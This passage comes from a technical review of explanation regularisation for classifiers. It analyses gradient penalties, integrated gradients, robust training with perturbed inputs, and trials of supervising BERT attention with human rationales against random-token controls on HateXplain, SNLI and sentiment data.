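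- a loss on input gradients adds *L* operations to compute the gradient, then *L* and *L* − 1 to pass back through both halves of the doubled network, for a total of 5*L* − 2

The ratio is about 2.5 for a deep network. It falls to about 2 (4*L* − 1 operations) if the penalty applies to the gradient of the classification loss, because the two losses can then share a backward pass. It is also about 2 for a ReLU network with a penalty on its linear outputs. Etmann's count is for networks that alternate linear layers with simple non-linear functions, so it is only a guide for transformers.

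Fel and colleagues mention a shortcut that computes the gradient in one chosen direction during the forward pass, so it needs no second backward pass. This works for suppressing a single known feature, but matching a human rationale requires a score for every word, and each word would need its own forward calculation.

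## What a zero gradient guarantees, and what training on perturbed inputs adds

An explanation loss on input gradients constrains every part of the network, but measures them only at the training inputs. A classifier can have a gradient of zero for a shortcut at every training input and still depend completely on that shortcut.

### A shortcut with zero slope

Take the movie reviews again, where unhappy reviewers write "movie" and happy ones write "film". Let the number *x* stand for that choice, with 0 for "film" and 1 for "movie", and suppose that the classifier's score for "negative" is

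$$g(x)=3x^2-2x^3,\qquad g'(x)=6x(1-x)$$

Every training review has an *x* of 0 or 1, and the slope is zero at both values. The squared gradient penalty is therefore zero on the whole training set, and raising its weight λ changes nothing. Input times gradient is also zero for both "film" (0 × 0) and "movie" (1 × 0). Yet replacing "film" with "movie" moves the score from 0 to 1. The slope reaches 1.5 at *x* = 0.5, but no review has that value.

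Two ReLU units can do the same as the cubic with max(0, 2*x* − 0.5) − max(0, 2*x* − 1.5), which stays at 0 until *x* = 0.25, rises to 1 at *x* = 0.75, and stays there. In a text classifier, "movie" and "film" are two separate vectors and no review contains a vector halfway between them, so the training data barely constrain what the network does there.

Ross saw related behaviour in a small two-dimensional experiment. When the gradient penalty was much larger than the classification loss, training set the gradients to zero in regions that were usually near the edges of the data. A penalty on second derivatives worked better. It would also detect the cubic, whose second derivative is 6 at *x* = 0 and −6 at *x* = 1, but not the ReLU version, which is straight at both points. Calculating exact second derivatives also multiplies the computation by the number of input dimensions.

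### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed *integrated gradients* for functions that flatten out in this way. The method compares an input *x* with a *baseline* *x*′, which stands for the absence of information, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

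For the cubic, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, this is the integral of 6*t*(1 − *t*) from 0 to 1, which equals 1, so integrated gradients attribute the full change in the score to the shortcut. More generally, the attributions of all the features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called *completeness*.

Integrated gradients take more computation than a single gradient because software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at *m* points. For the cubic, evenly spaced points give 1 − 1/*m*², or 0.75 with two points and 0.9975 with twenty. Real networks are less smooth. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5 per cent, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. That is practical for explaining a few predictions, but training would repeat the calculation for every example at every step. *Improving performance of deep learning models with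 axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which training on integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 0, "movie" scores 1 and "film" scores 0. With a baseline of 1, "movie" scores 0 and "film" scores −1. An input that equals its baseline scores zero, so a black baseline image gives every black pixel a score of zero. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline. No real word has this vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

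The choice of baseline can change how faithful an attribution map scores. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients for 500 ImageNet photographs scored 0.156 on a faithfulness measure with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the map.

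Erion and colleagues reduce both problems with *expected gradients*. At each training step, they draw a random training example as the baseline and a random point on the line, so each step needs only one extra gradient and the averaging happens over the course of training. If half the reviews contain "movie", the expected score is 0.5 for "movie" and −0.5 for "film", so neither word gets a zero score just because it matches the baseline.

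*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) trains on integrated gradients because ordinary gradients can saturate near the input. But a score of zero is still not a guarantee when features interact. Let *s* be 1 if the shortcut is present, *r* be 1 if the marked word is present, and the output be

$$f(s,r)=s\,(r-\tfrac12)$$

Suppose that *s* and *r* always agree in the training data. From a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the slope in *s* rises from −½ to ½ and averages zero, so integrated gradients assign a score of zero to the shortcut and the whole output of ½ to the marked word. At the input (0, 0), both scores are zero, so a penalty on the shortcut's score is zero for every training example. But if a new review has the marked word without the shortcut, the output is 0 instead of ½, the same as if the marked word were missing.

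### Logits and probabilities

Whoever trains on gradients must also choose which output to differentiate. The classification head first computes one raw score per class, called a *logit*, and a softmax then turns the logits $f_i$ into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradient of a single logit can be almost anything. Adding the same function *h*(*x*) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because its exponential cancels:

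$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+h(x)}}=\frac{e^{h(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{h(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=p_i(x)$$

But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla h$.

This makes an explanation loss on the predicted class's logit easy to game. If the loss penalises gradients on unmarked words, the network can subtract its largest logit from all the logits. The predicted class's logit is then always zero, and so is its gradient. If the loss rewards large gradients on marked words, the network can add an *h* that responds strongly to "hate" and raises the logits for "positive" and "negative" equally. Neither change affects the probabilities, so the classification loss doesn't prevent them.

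*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After a change to the network that did not affect its probabilities, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same. The change was deliberate, so the experiment shows that such networks exist, not that explanation losses lead to them. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes the general case, in which every logit has the same slope with respect to a feature, so the probabilities do not respond to that feature locally, however steep the slope.

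Probabilities have a different weakness. With two classes, they depend only on *z*, the difference between the two logits. The slope of each possible target is the slope of *z* times the factor in the next table, where *p* is the probability of the predicted class.

| Output that the loss differentiates | Multiplier (absolute value) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the logits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
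| Probability of the predicted class | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| Log-probability of the predicted class | 1 − *p* | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities | 2*p* − 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.998 |

A classifier can therefore shrink a penalty on the predicted class's probability, or its logarithm, by becoming more confident, without using the shortcut any less. The sum of log-probabilities, which Ross and colleagues used in 2017, avoids this problem but gives no signal for examples on the decision boundary. The difference between the logits avoids both problems and is unaffected by the shift *h*, so it looks like the safest choice for two classes.

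No choice of output makes a gradient fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a tiny, rapid wave, ε sin(*mx*), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and *m* = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 10.

### Why gradient penalties need a smooth model

The cubic is flat at both words but steep in between. Any function that climbs from 0 to 1 with flat ends must have a slope above 1 somewhere. If something else in training kept all slopes at or below 1, the classifier could no longer both satisfy the gradient penalty and use the shortcut in full. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, has roughly this effect, but it also limits how sharply the classifier can respond to "hate".

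Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, turn this trade-off into a theorem. They consider a regression with two input features, of which the second is irrelevant. They place a *Gaussian process* prior on the function *f*, which is a probability distribution over functions, with the kernel

$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\right)$$

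The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far feature *i* must change before the output changes much. Heo and colleagues draw each $1/\theta_i^2$ from the same gamma distribution, whose mean τ is small for smooth functions and large for rough ones.

**Theorem 1** concerns gradient penalties. If the slope in the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, then moving that feature by δ changes the output as follows:

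$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\ \ge\ 2\delta\tau\;\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\right)$$

Θ means that the quantity grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The bound contains τ, so making the output insensitive to the irrelevant feature requires a small τ, which makes the whole function smoother. Separate smoothness settings for each feature would avoid the trade-off, but Heo and colleagues point out that deep networks do not have them.

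The proof assumes that the input lies much further than δ from every training point along the irrelevant feature. It also multiplies inequalities by terms that depend on the labels and may be negative, which could reverse them. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how sensitivity scales with roughness than for a strict minimum. Similarly, a result for two-layer ReLU networks shows that even with zero gradients at the training points, the output can change by an amount that grows with the squared size of the weights and the distance moved.

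**Theorem 2** concerns *robust training*, which changes the irrelevant features during training and requires the prediction to stay correct. Call an input covered if its loss is below a small threshold, and let *C* be the largest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any input to the nearest covered one. Then

$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)|\ \le\ 2C\,\tau\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance from an input to its nearest training point along that feature, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. The roughness τ is still there, but better coverage can now shrink the bound without any smoothing. If training covers every input, *C* is zero and so is the bound. The proof uses the same Gaussian process and treats covered inputs that differ only in the irrelevant feature as having equal outputs, although a small loss only makes them similar. It also takes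 coverage as given, and achieving it is the hard part.

### Three ways to perturb the irrelevant features

With a mask *m* that is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, the objective of Heo and colleagues is

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f(x^{(n)}),y^{(n)}\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x^{(n)}+\epsilon\odot m^{(n)}),y^{(n)}\big)\Big\}$$

θ again stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the classification loss. The second term is the highest loss that any change of up to κ in each irrelevant feature can cause, and α sets its weight. For the cubic, with κ = 1, this term would penalise a classifier whose answer changed when "film" became "movie". Finding the worst change exactly is usually impossible, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations.

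- *Random noise* replaces the maximum with an average over random changes.
- *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) looks for a harmful change by following the gradient of the loss, in seven steps in their experiments. It can miss the worst case, and a search that began exactly on a flat part of the cubic would have no slope to follow.
- *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) passes a range of inputs through the network and computes a range that is certain to contain every output. It then trains on the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others.

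IBP can compute ranges that are wider than the true ones. In the two-unit ReLU example, the first unit lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so IBP puts their difference between −0.5 and 1.5, while the true range is 0 to 1. The extra width accumulates over layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP only for networks with fewer than four layers.

**Proposition 1** describes a weakness of robust training when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose that *D* irrelevant features each equal the label *y*, and that one relevant feature equals *y* plus noise with variance 1/*K*. Training a linear model with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives these weights:

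$$w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ each},\qquad w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K}$$

With *K* = 10, one irrelevant feature gets 9 per cent of the total weight, ten together get half, and a thousand together get 99 per cent. The noise differs from feature to feature, so averaging many features cancels it and recovers the label.

The result assumes a linear model, independent noise and irrelevant features that predict the label perfectly. It does not directly apply to worst-case changes, which can push all the irrelevant features in the same direction and so do not cancel. Heo and colleagues extend the point to PGD and IBP, arguing that the worst case is harder to find when there are more dimensions to search. They combine these methods with a gradient penalty because the penalty does not require a search.

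### Results on four image datasets

Each dataset has a known shortcut:

- In *Decoy-MNIST*, half of each image is a handwritten digit and the other half is a colour that reveals the label during training. In the test images, the colour matches a different label.
- In the *plant* data, the classifier should detect leaf disease but can use the background. The test images have a uniform background.
- In *ISIC*, the classifier should detect skin cancer, but half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do.
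- In *Salient-ImageNet*, people approved masks of irrelevant regions in ordinary photographs. Heo and colleagues use about 600 images from six classes.

The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, and also worst-group accuracy for the first three datasets. The groups are the classes, except in ISIC, where non-cancerous images with and without a patch form separate groups. The last row gives relative core sensitivity, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a model depends more on the relevant regions.

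| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Random noise | PGD | IBP | PGD + gradient penalty | IBP + gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST, average | 15.1 | 72.5 | 29.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Decoy-MNIST, worst group | 10.5 | 46.2 | 19.5 | 51.4 | 47.6 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Plant, average | 71.3 | 72.4 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.4 | 81.7 |
| Plant, worst group | 54.8 | 68.2 | 64.5 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
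| ISIC, average | 77.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| ISIC, worst group | 55.9 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| Salient-ImageNet, average | 96.4 | 88.3 | – | 93.8 | – | 94.6 | – |
| Salient-ImageNet, core sensitivity | 47.9 | 52.5 | – | 58.7 | – | 65.0 | – |

As Proposition 1 would suggest, the combination makes by far the biggest difference on Decoy-MNIST, where half of every image is irrelevant. The gradients there also fit the theory. With the gradient penalty alone, the median gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but that was still 26 per cent of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had flattened the response to both. With IBP alone, the decoy gradient was much larger (6.7) but only 5 per cent of the digit gradient.

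The advantage is smaller on the other datasets. On the plant data, PGD alone did slightly better than PGD with the gradient penalty. On ISIC, the worst-group accuracy of the gradient penalty varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so its difference from PGD may be due to chance. Heo and colleagues also designed this version of Decoy-MNIST to be hard, because all the methods did about equally well on an earlier one. They chose settings using validation images with the misleading colours. In most applications, nobody would have such images for an unknown shortcut.

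Smoothing can lower accuracy. On Salient-ImageNet, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4 to 88.3 per cent, while PGD with the penalty kept it at 94.6. On ISIC, the penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent but lowered it on cancerous images from 79.6 to 63.2.

Robust training did not remove the ISIC shortcut either. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patch in non-cancerous images, accuracy fell from 99.0 to 62.2 per cent for PGD and from 98.5 to 81.6 per cent for IBP. Adding the gradient penalty to IBP gave almost the same result, 82.5 per cent. The results for PGD and IBP varied by about 17 points between runs, but even the higher accuracies represent a large drop.

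Two smaller tests on Decoy-MNIST are relevant to the choice of attribution method. Training on integrated gradients gave a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6 per cent, compared with 46.2 for the plain gradient penalty, so the stronger mathematical properties of integrated gradients did not help here. In a small vision transformer, supervising attention maps left worst-group accuracy at 8.1 per cent, the same as ordinary training. PGD raised it to 37.4 per cent, and adding attention supervision to PGD increased it only to 39.4.

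On ISIC, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, while IBP took 2.2 times as long and PGD 4.9 times. Combining the gradient penalty with IBP took 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, and combining it with PGD took 7.0 times as long.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) combines the two ideas by penalising large gradients on irrelevant features throughout a neighbourhood of each training input. For the cubic, this penalty would include the steep middle section. Across four datasets, including Decoy-MNIST, ISIC and the plant data, the version that uses guaranteed bounds had the best average and worst-group accuracy in all but one comparison.

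### When masking is a valid test

Perturbed inputs also matter for checking a classifier after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing a word with a mask token, and set two conditions:

- *Agreement:* the change in the output that the attribution predicts must be within a tolerance ξ of the change that the intervention actually causes.
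- *Validity:* the interventions must be of a kind that the model met in training, or that training explicitly prepared it for.

The gradient of the cubic fails on agreement because it predicts no change when "film" is replaced with "movie", but the actual change is 1. Masking a word and using the measured change as its score satisfies agreement automatically. But if the classifier has never seen a masked input, the score may only reflect how it reacts to strange text, which is also a problem for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

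Madsen and colleagues meet the validity condition by training with masks from the start. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens with anywhere from none to all of the text masked. A text classifier could also be trained on masked text, but the labels need care. If "hate" is masked in "I hate this movie" and the label stays "negative", training rewards the classifier for predicting "negative" from words like "movie". Masking only words that annotators did not mark avoids this, but leaves the classifier unprepared for tests that remove "hate". Zaidan and colleagues had a better solution in 2007, when they deleted the marked phrases and required the classifier to be *less* confident without them.

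Masking unmarked words makes the strong assumption that the label never depends on them. If an annotator marks only "hate" in "I don't hate this movie", robust training would teach the classifier to ignore "don't". The image datasets mostly avoid this problem because their masks mark a known shortcut, whereas a human rationale marks some of the relevant words without showing whether the other words matter.

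Agreement and validity also do not determine which output to measure. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the change in a single logit when a mask replaces the word. As with a logit gradient, adding *h*(*x*) to every logit can shift this score without changing any probability. The score changes by the difference in *h* between the full and the masked text. Measuring the change in the difference between two logits would cancel this shift.

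## Trials of supervised attention and their random-token controls

Attention became the usual target for explanation regularisation after several trials in which supervising it seemed to produce better classifiers for little extra computation. Most of those trials compared a classifier trained on labels and rationales with one trained on labels alone. This comparison does not show whether the rationales themselves helped, because pushing attention towards any fixed set of words changes how a network trains. A stricter design adds a third classifier trained to attend to randomly chosen words.

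### The trials that made attention the usual target

In 2021, Mathew, Saha and colleagues released HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts that annotators had labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. For offensive and hateful posts, the annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. According to *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025), Mathew and colleagues averaged these highlights over annotators, turned the averages into a target with a softmax, and penalised the cross-entropy between the attention weights and the target. They trained both BERT and a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, in this way.

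The table gives the results that Eilertsen and colleagues report. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the three classes. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to average precision.

| Measure | BERT, labels only | BERT, with rationales | Recurrent, labels only | Recurrent, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.614 | 0.629 |
| Agreement, attention | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.643 | 0.841 |
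| Agreement, LIME | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.650 | 0.685 |
| Comprehensiveness, attention | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.278 | 0.281 |

Both networks classified slightly better when trained with rationales. BERT also got better at telling toxic from normal posts among those that mention an identity group, where its AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.807. But BERT's attention agreed less with the rationales after this training, so closer agreement can hardly explain its gains. In the recurrent network, agreement rose by 0.198 for the guided attention but by only 0.035 for LIME, a held-out attribution method.

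Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) reported a much larger trial in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the premise describes a dog swimming towards a camera and the hypothesis describes a dog asleep in bed, the label is "contradiction". An annotator's written explanation that a dog cannot sleep while it swims supplies "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" as the rationale. The task has a well-known shortcut, because the wording of the hypothesis alone often reveals the label.

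Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on 550,152 sentence pairs, with a squared-error loss on the CLS attention in the last layer. They first supervised each of the twelve heads on its own, then kept the three that helped most, reasoning that different heads have different functions. As a random control, they shuffled the target weights within each sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the main figures are averages over 25 training runs.

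| Test data | Labels only | Human rationales | Shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the training data) | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard (pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong) | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI (other genres) | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.4 |
| HANS (pairs built to defeat simple rules) | 56.83 | 58.42 | – |
| ANLI (pairs written to fool models) | 31.81 | 31.41 | – |

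The gains are small but, with 25 runs, statistically significant on every test set except ANLI. The gain on SNLI-hard is about twice the gain on the full test set, as expected if the classifier depended a little less on the hypothesis alone. With all twelve heads supervised, the share of last-layer attention on the premise and the separator after it also rose, from 23 to 51 per cent. Stacey and colleagues used no held-out attribution method, so the evidence that the classifier's reliance changed comes from the test scores.

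Joshi and colleagues compared attention and input-times-gradient as training targets. They trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on either short movie-review snippets (SST) or natural language inference, then tested it on data from other sources. The scores are accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for inference, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Guided attribution and scoring function | SST | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Long movie reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
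|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, squared error | 94.7 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 48.6 |
| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Input times gradient, squared error | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 79.0 | 54.2 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

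The classifiers were trained on SST (first column) and e-SNLI (fifth column). On SST, the choice of target made almost no difference. Out of domain, attention did well on sentiment, while input times gradient did better on inference. The largest attention gain, 6.8 points on long movie reviews, is about the size of the standard deviation between ordinary runs on those reviews, so three runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

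Joshi and colleagues also found that crowdworkers took about 110 seconds to add rationales to a review that already had a label, and about 141 seconds to label a new review. Half an hour of adding rationales improved out-of-domain accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews.

Two other results make it less clear that the human marks produced these gains. Using input times gradient and absolute error, Joshi and colleagues replaced the individual marks with a general list of sentiment words. Accuracy on long movie reviews was 95.8 per cent with the word list and 94.8 with the marks, although the word list did worse on deliberately edited reviews. During training on SST, the explanation loss fell by 48 per cent with order loss but by only 1.3 per cent with absolute error. Yet among the input-times-gradient versions, absolute error gave the best out-of-domain sentiment scores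 and order loss the worst. Percentages for different loss functions are not strictly comparable, but after such a small fall, closer agreement with the marks is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. Joshi and colleagues warn that when the explanation loss does not fall, a slightly higher score is probably due to lucky random seeds.

### Supervising one head out of 144

Eilertsen and colleagues designed Supervised Rational Attention to produce self-explaining classifiers for hate speech. The method supervises the CLS attention of a single BERT head, head 7 of layer 8. Both numbers count from zero, so the head is in the ninth of twelve layers. The explanation loss measures only this head, out of 144 in the network.

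The loss is the squared error between the head's attention weights and a rationale of zeros and ones. A word is marked with a one if at least half of the annotators who gave rationales chose it. Since the attention weights sum to one, the loss cannot reach zero when several words are marked. It is lowest when the head divides its attention equally among the marked words and gives the rest none. Posts labelled normal have no explanation loss.

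Eilertsen and colleagues trained this classifier on HateXplain with eleven penalty weights between 0 and 100. They measured agreement mainly by *IoU F1*, which compares the words the map highlights with the marked words. A post counts as a match if the number of words in both sets, divided by the number in either set, exceeds 0.5. Token F1 compares the two sets word by word. The last column is the AUC for telling toxic from normal posts that mention an identity group.

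| Penalty weight | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Macro F1 (classification) | AUC, posts mentioning a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.605 | 0.669 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

The head's agreement with the rationales rose about thirtyfold, while both classification measures barely changed. With 7,000 Portuguese comments from a similar dataset, IoU F1 rose from 0 to 0.751 and macro F1 from 0.903 to 0.905.

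Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that the classifier learns to focus on the evidence that people use, with almost no loss of accuracy. In one example, a post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. In ordinary BERT, the chosen head's attention is scattered across neutral words, and the correct label, "hate speech", has a probability of 7 per cent. After supervision, the head attends to the metaphor and the probability is 39 per cent, though "offensive" is still the more likely label at 60 per cent. The two networks were trained separately, so some of the difference may not be due to the rationales.

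The erasure tests do not show greater reliance on the highlighted words. Greater reliance should have raised comprehensiveness, but at the chosen penalty weight of 10 it was 0.417, compared with 0.447 for unsupervised BERT attention. The unsupervised figure appears to come from the 2021 trial, so the difference of 0.03 means little in either direction. Still, there is no sign that comprehensiveness rose along with IoU F1. Eilertsen and colleagues interpret the score as a sign that the classifier uses both the highlighted words and the wider context.

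Sufficiency did improve, from 0.057 to −0.013, so the classifier was slightly more confident when it saw only the highlighted words than when it saw the whole post. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the marked words in a hateful post are often the slurs, and an ordinary classifier would probably also classify a post as hateful if it saw only those.

The gap appears larger in the Portuguese results. Comprehensiveness was 0.454 for the supervised attention, compared with 0.909 for words chosen by LIME and 0.846 for words chosen by SHAP in the same type of network without supervision. Those baselines come from another team's experiments, which may have removed different numbers of words, but the difference suggests the supervised head misses much of what the prediction depends on.

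Comparing results across experiments can also make supervision look more effective than it is. Eilertsen and colleagues point to improved detection of toxic posts about identity groups, with an AUC of 0.835 compared with 0.763 for the BERT that Mathew and colleagues trained on rationales. But their classifier reached 0.817 with a penalty weight of zero, so most of that improvement came from other differences between the experiments.

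#### Why every head works equally well

Eilertsen and colleagues repeated the training with other heads and layers. When they supervised the average attention of a whole layer, IoU F1 ranged from 0.523 to 0.541 across layers 6 to 11. When they supervised one head in layer 8, it ranged from 0.528 to 0.551 across all twelve heads. Macro F1 varied by about 0.02 in both cases, roughly what chance differences between runs would produce. They take this as a sign that the method is robust.

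Another interpretation is that the network satisfies the loss within the supervised head, though this is an inference they did not test. Almost any head can learn to attend to marked words, much as a small word-tagging model would, and the other heads can keep processing the information needed for classification. One head supplies only 64 of the 768 numbers in its layer's combined attention output, before $W_O$ mixes them, and the residual connection bypasses the attention step. This would explain why the choice of supervised head hardly matters, and why a penalty weight of 0.05 was enough for about two-thirds of the total rise in IoU F1 without visibly affecting classification.

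The experiment by Stacey and colleagues is a reason to qualify this conclusion. When they supervised three heads in the last layer, the share of attention on the premise in the layer below also rose, from 31 to 55 per cent, so some of the influence of an attention loss spreads beyond the heads it is applied to. The choice of head also affected accuracy in their trial.

Ordinary BERT may already rely on the marked words in hateful posts, in which case supervision only makes one head's attention reflect that reliance. That would still count as gaming, but harmless gaming. Disabling the supervised head after training would help to show whether the predictions depend on it, but not whether the network relies on the marked words more than it did before supervision.

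### Random words in place of rationales

Herrewijnen and colleagues added the random control to a wide range of experiments. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later transformer, on long movie reviews (IMDb), SST, HateXplain and a set of comments labelled by their stance on a topic. They supervised the CLS attention in the last layer, averaged over heads, with four kinds of training:

- no explanation loss
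- human rationales as the target
- random words as the target, as many as the annotators had marked and, where possible, only unmarked ones
- a loss that rewards spreading attention evenly over all the words

The random target is a harsher control than the shuffled one Stacey and colleagues used, because it steers attention away from the words people consider relevant. If the content of the rationales mattered, classifiers trained on the random target should have done worse than those trained on human rationales.

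Often they did not. The table gives BERT's macro F1 after training on 500 texts, averaged over three runs. Attention mass is a loss that sums the attention on words outside the target.

| Explanation loss | IMDb, human | IMDb, random | SST, human | SST, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
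| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Ordinary training, without an explanation loss, scored 0.74 on IMDb and 0.85 on SST, and spreading the attention evenly scored 0.73 and 0.86. Every other version beat ordinary training, including all those with random targets, and the same happened out of domain. For BERT trained on 500 IMDb reviews, a KL divergence loss raised F1 on Yelp reviews from 0.53 to 0.80 with human rationales and to 0.78 with random words. Researchers running any of the trials without a random control could have seen gains like these and credited them to the rationales.

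The gains may be smaller than they appear. The unguided IMDb score of 0.74 has a standard deviation of 0.16 over three runs, so a single bad run may account for much of the gap. Herrewijnen and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate separately for each explanation loss. For ordinary training on 100 SST snippets, the chosen rate was hundreds of times lower than those for most of the supervised versions, which probably left that classifier almost untrained. This problem affects the comparison between human and random words less than the comparison with ordinary training. With all the training data, the differences between the versions were small.

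#### SHAP does not follow the attention

To see whether guiding attention had changed which tokens the classifier relied on, Herrewijnen and colleagues computed SHAP explanations for 100 test texts per dataset (21 for the stance data) and compared them with the human rationales. Across their experiments, the plausibility AUC of SHAP correlated with F1 but not with the plausibility AUC of the guided attention. SHAP explanations therefore tended to match the human rationales more closely when the classifier was more accurate.

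Two of their results show why the random control matters for this check as well. The table gives plausibility AUC for squared error.

| Classifier and attribution | No explanation loss | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 500 SST snippets, attention | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| BERT, 500 SST snippets, SHAP | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeBERTa, all of HateXplain, attention | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
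| DeBERTa, all of HateXplain, SHAP | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

On SST, training attention on human rationales changed the attention map greatly but barely changed SHAP, as one would expect from gaming. On HateXplain, it raised the SHAP score from 0.57 to 0.72, but training on random words raised it to 0.70 while leaving the attention map at chance level. Most of the SHAP improvement therefore did not depend on which words humans had marked, although without the control it would have looked like proof that the classifier had learned to use the rationale.

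These results are for top-layer attention. Herrewijnen and colleagues report in a footnote that using attention rollout did not significantly change the results. Ferreira and colleagues checked with other held-out methods and likewise found no greater reliance on the rationale after supervising top-layer attention.

#### The shuffled-label test

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that random words help by making it harder for the network to memorise its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a network could fit the training data only by memorising it. Ordinary BERT began to memorise it after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The networks with an attention loss did not settle on a fit, and the curves for human and random words looked much alike. The researchers conclude that attention supervision mostly works as noise that prevents overfitting.

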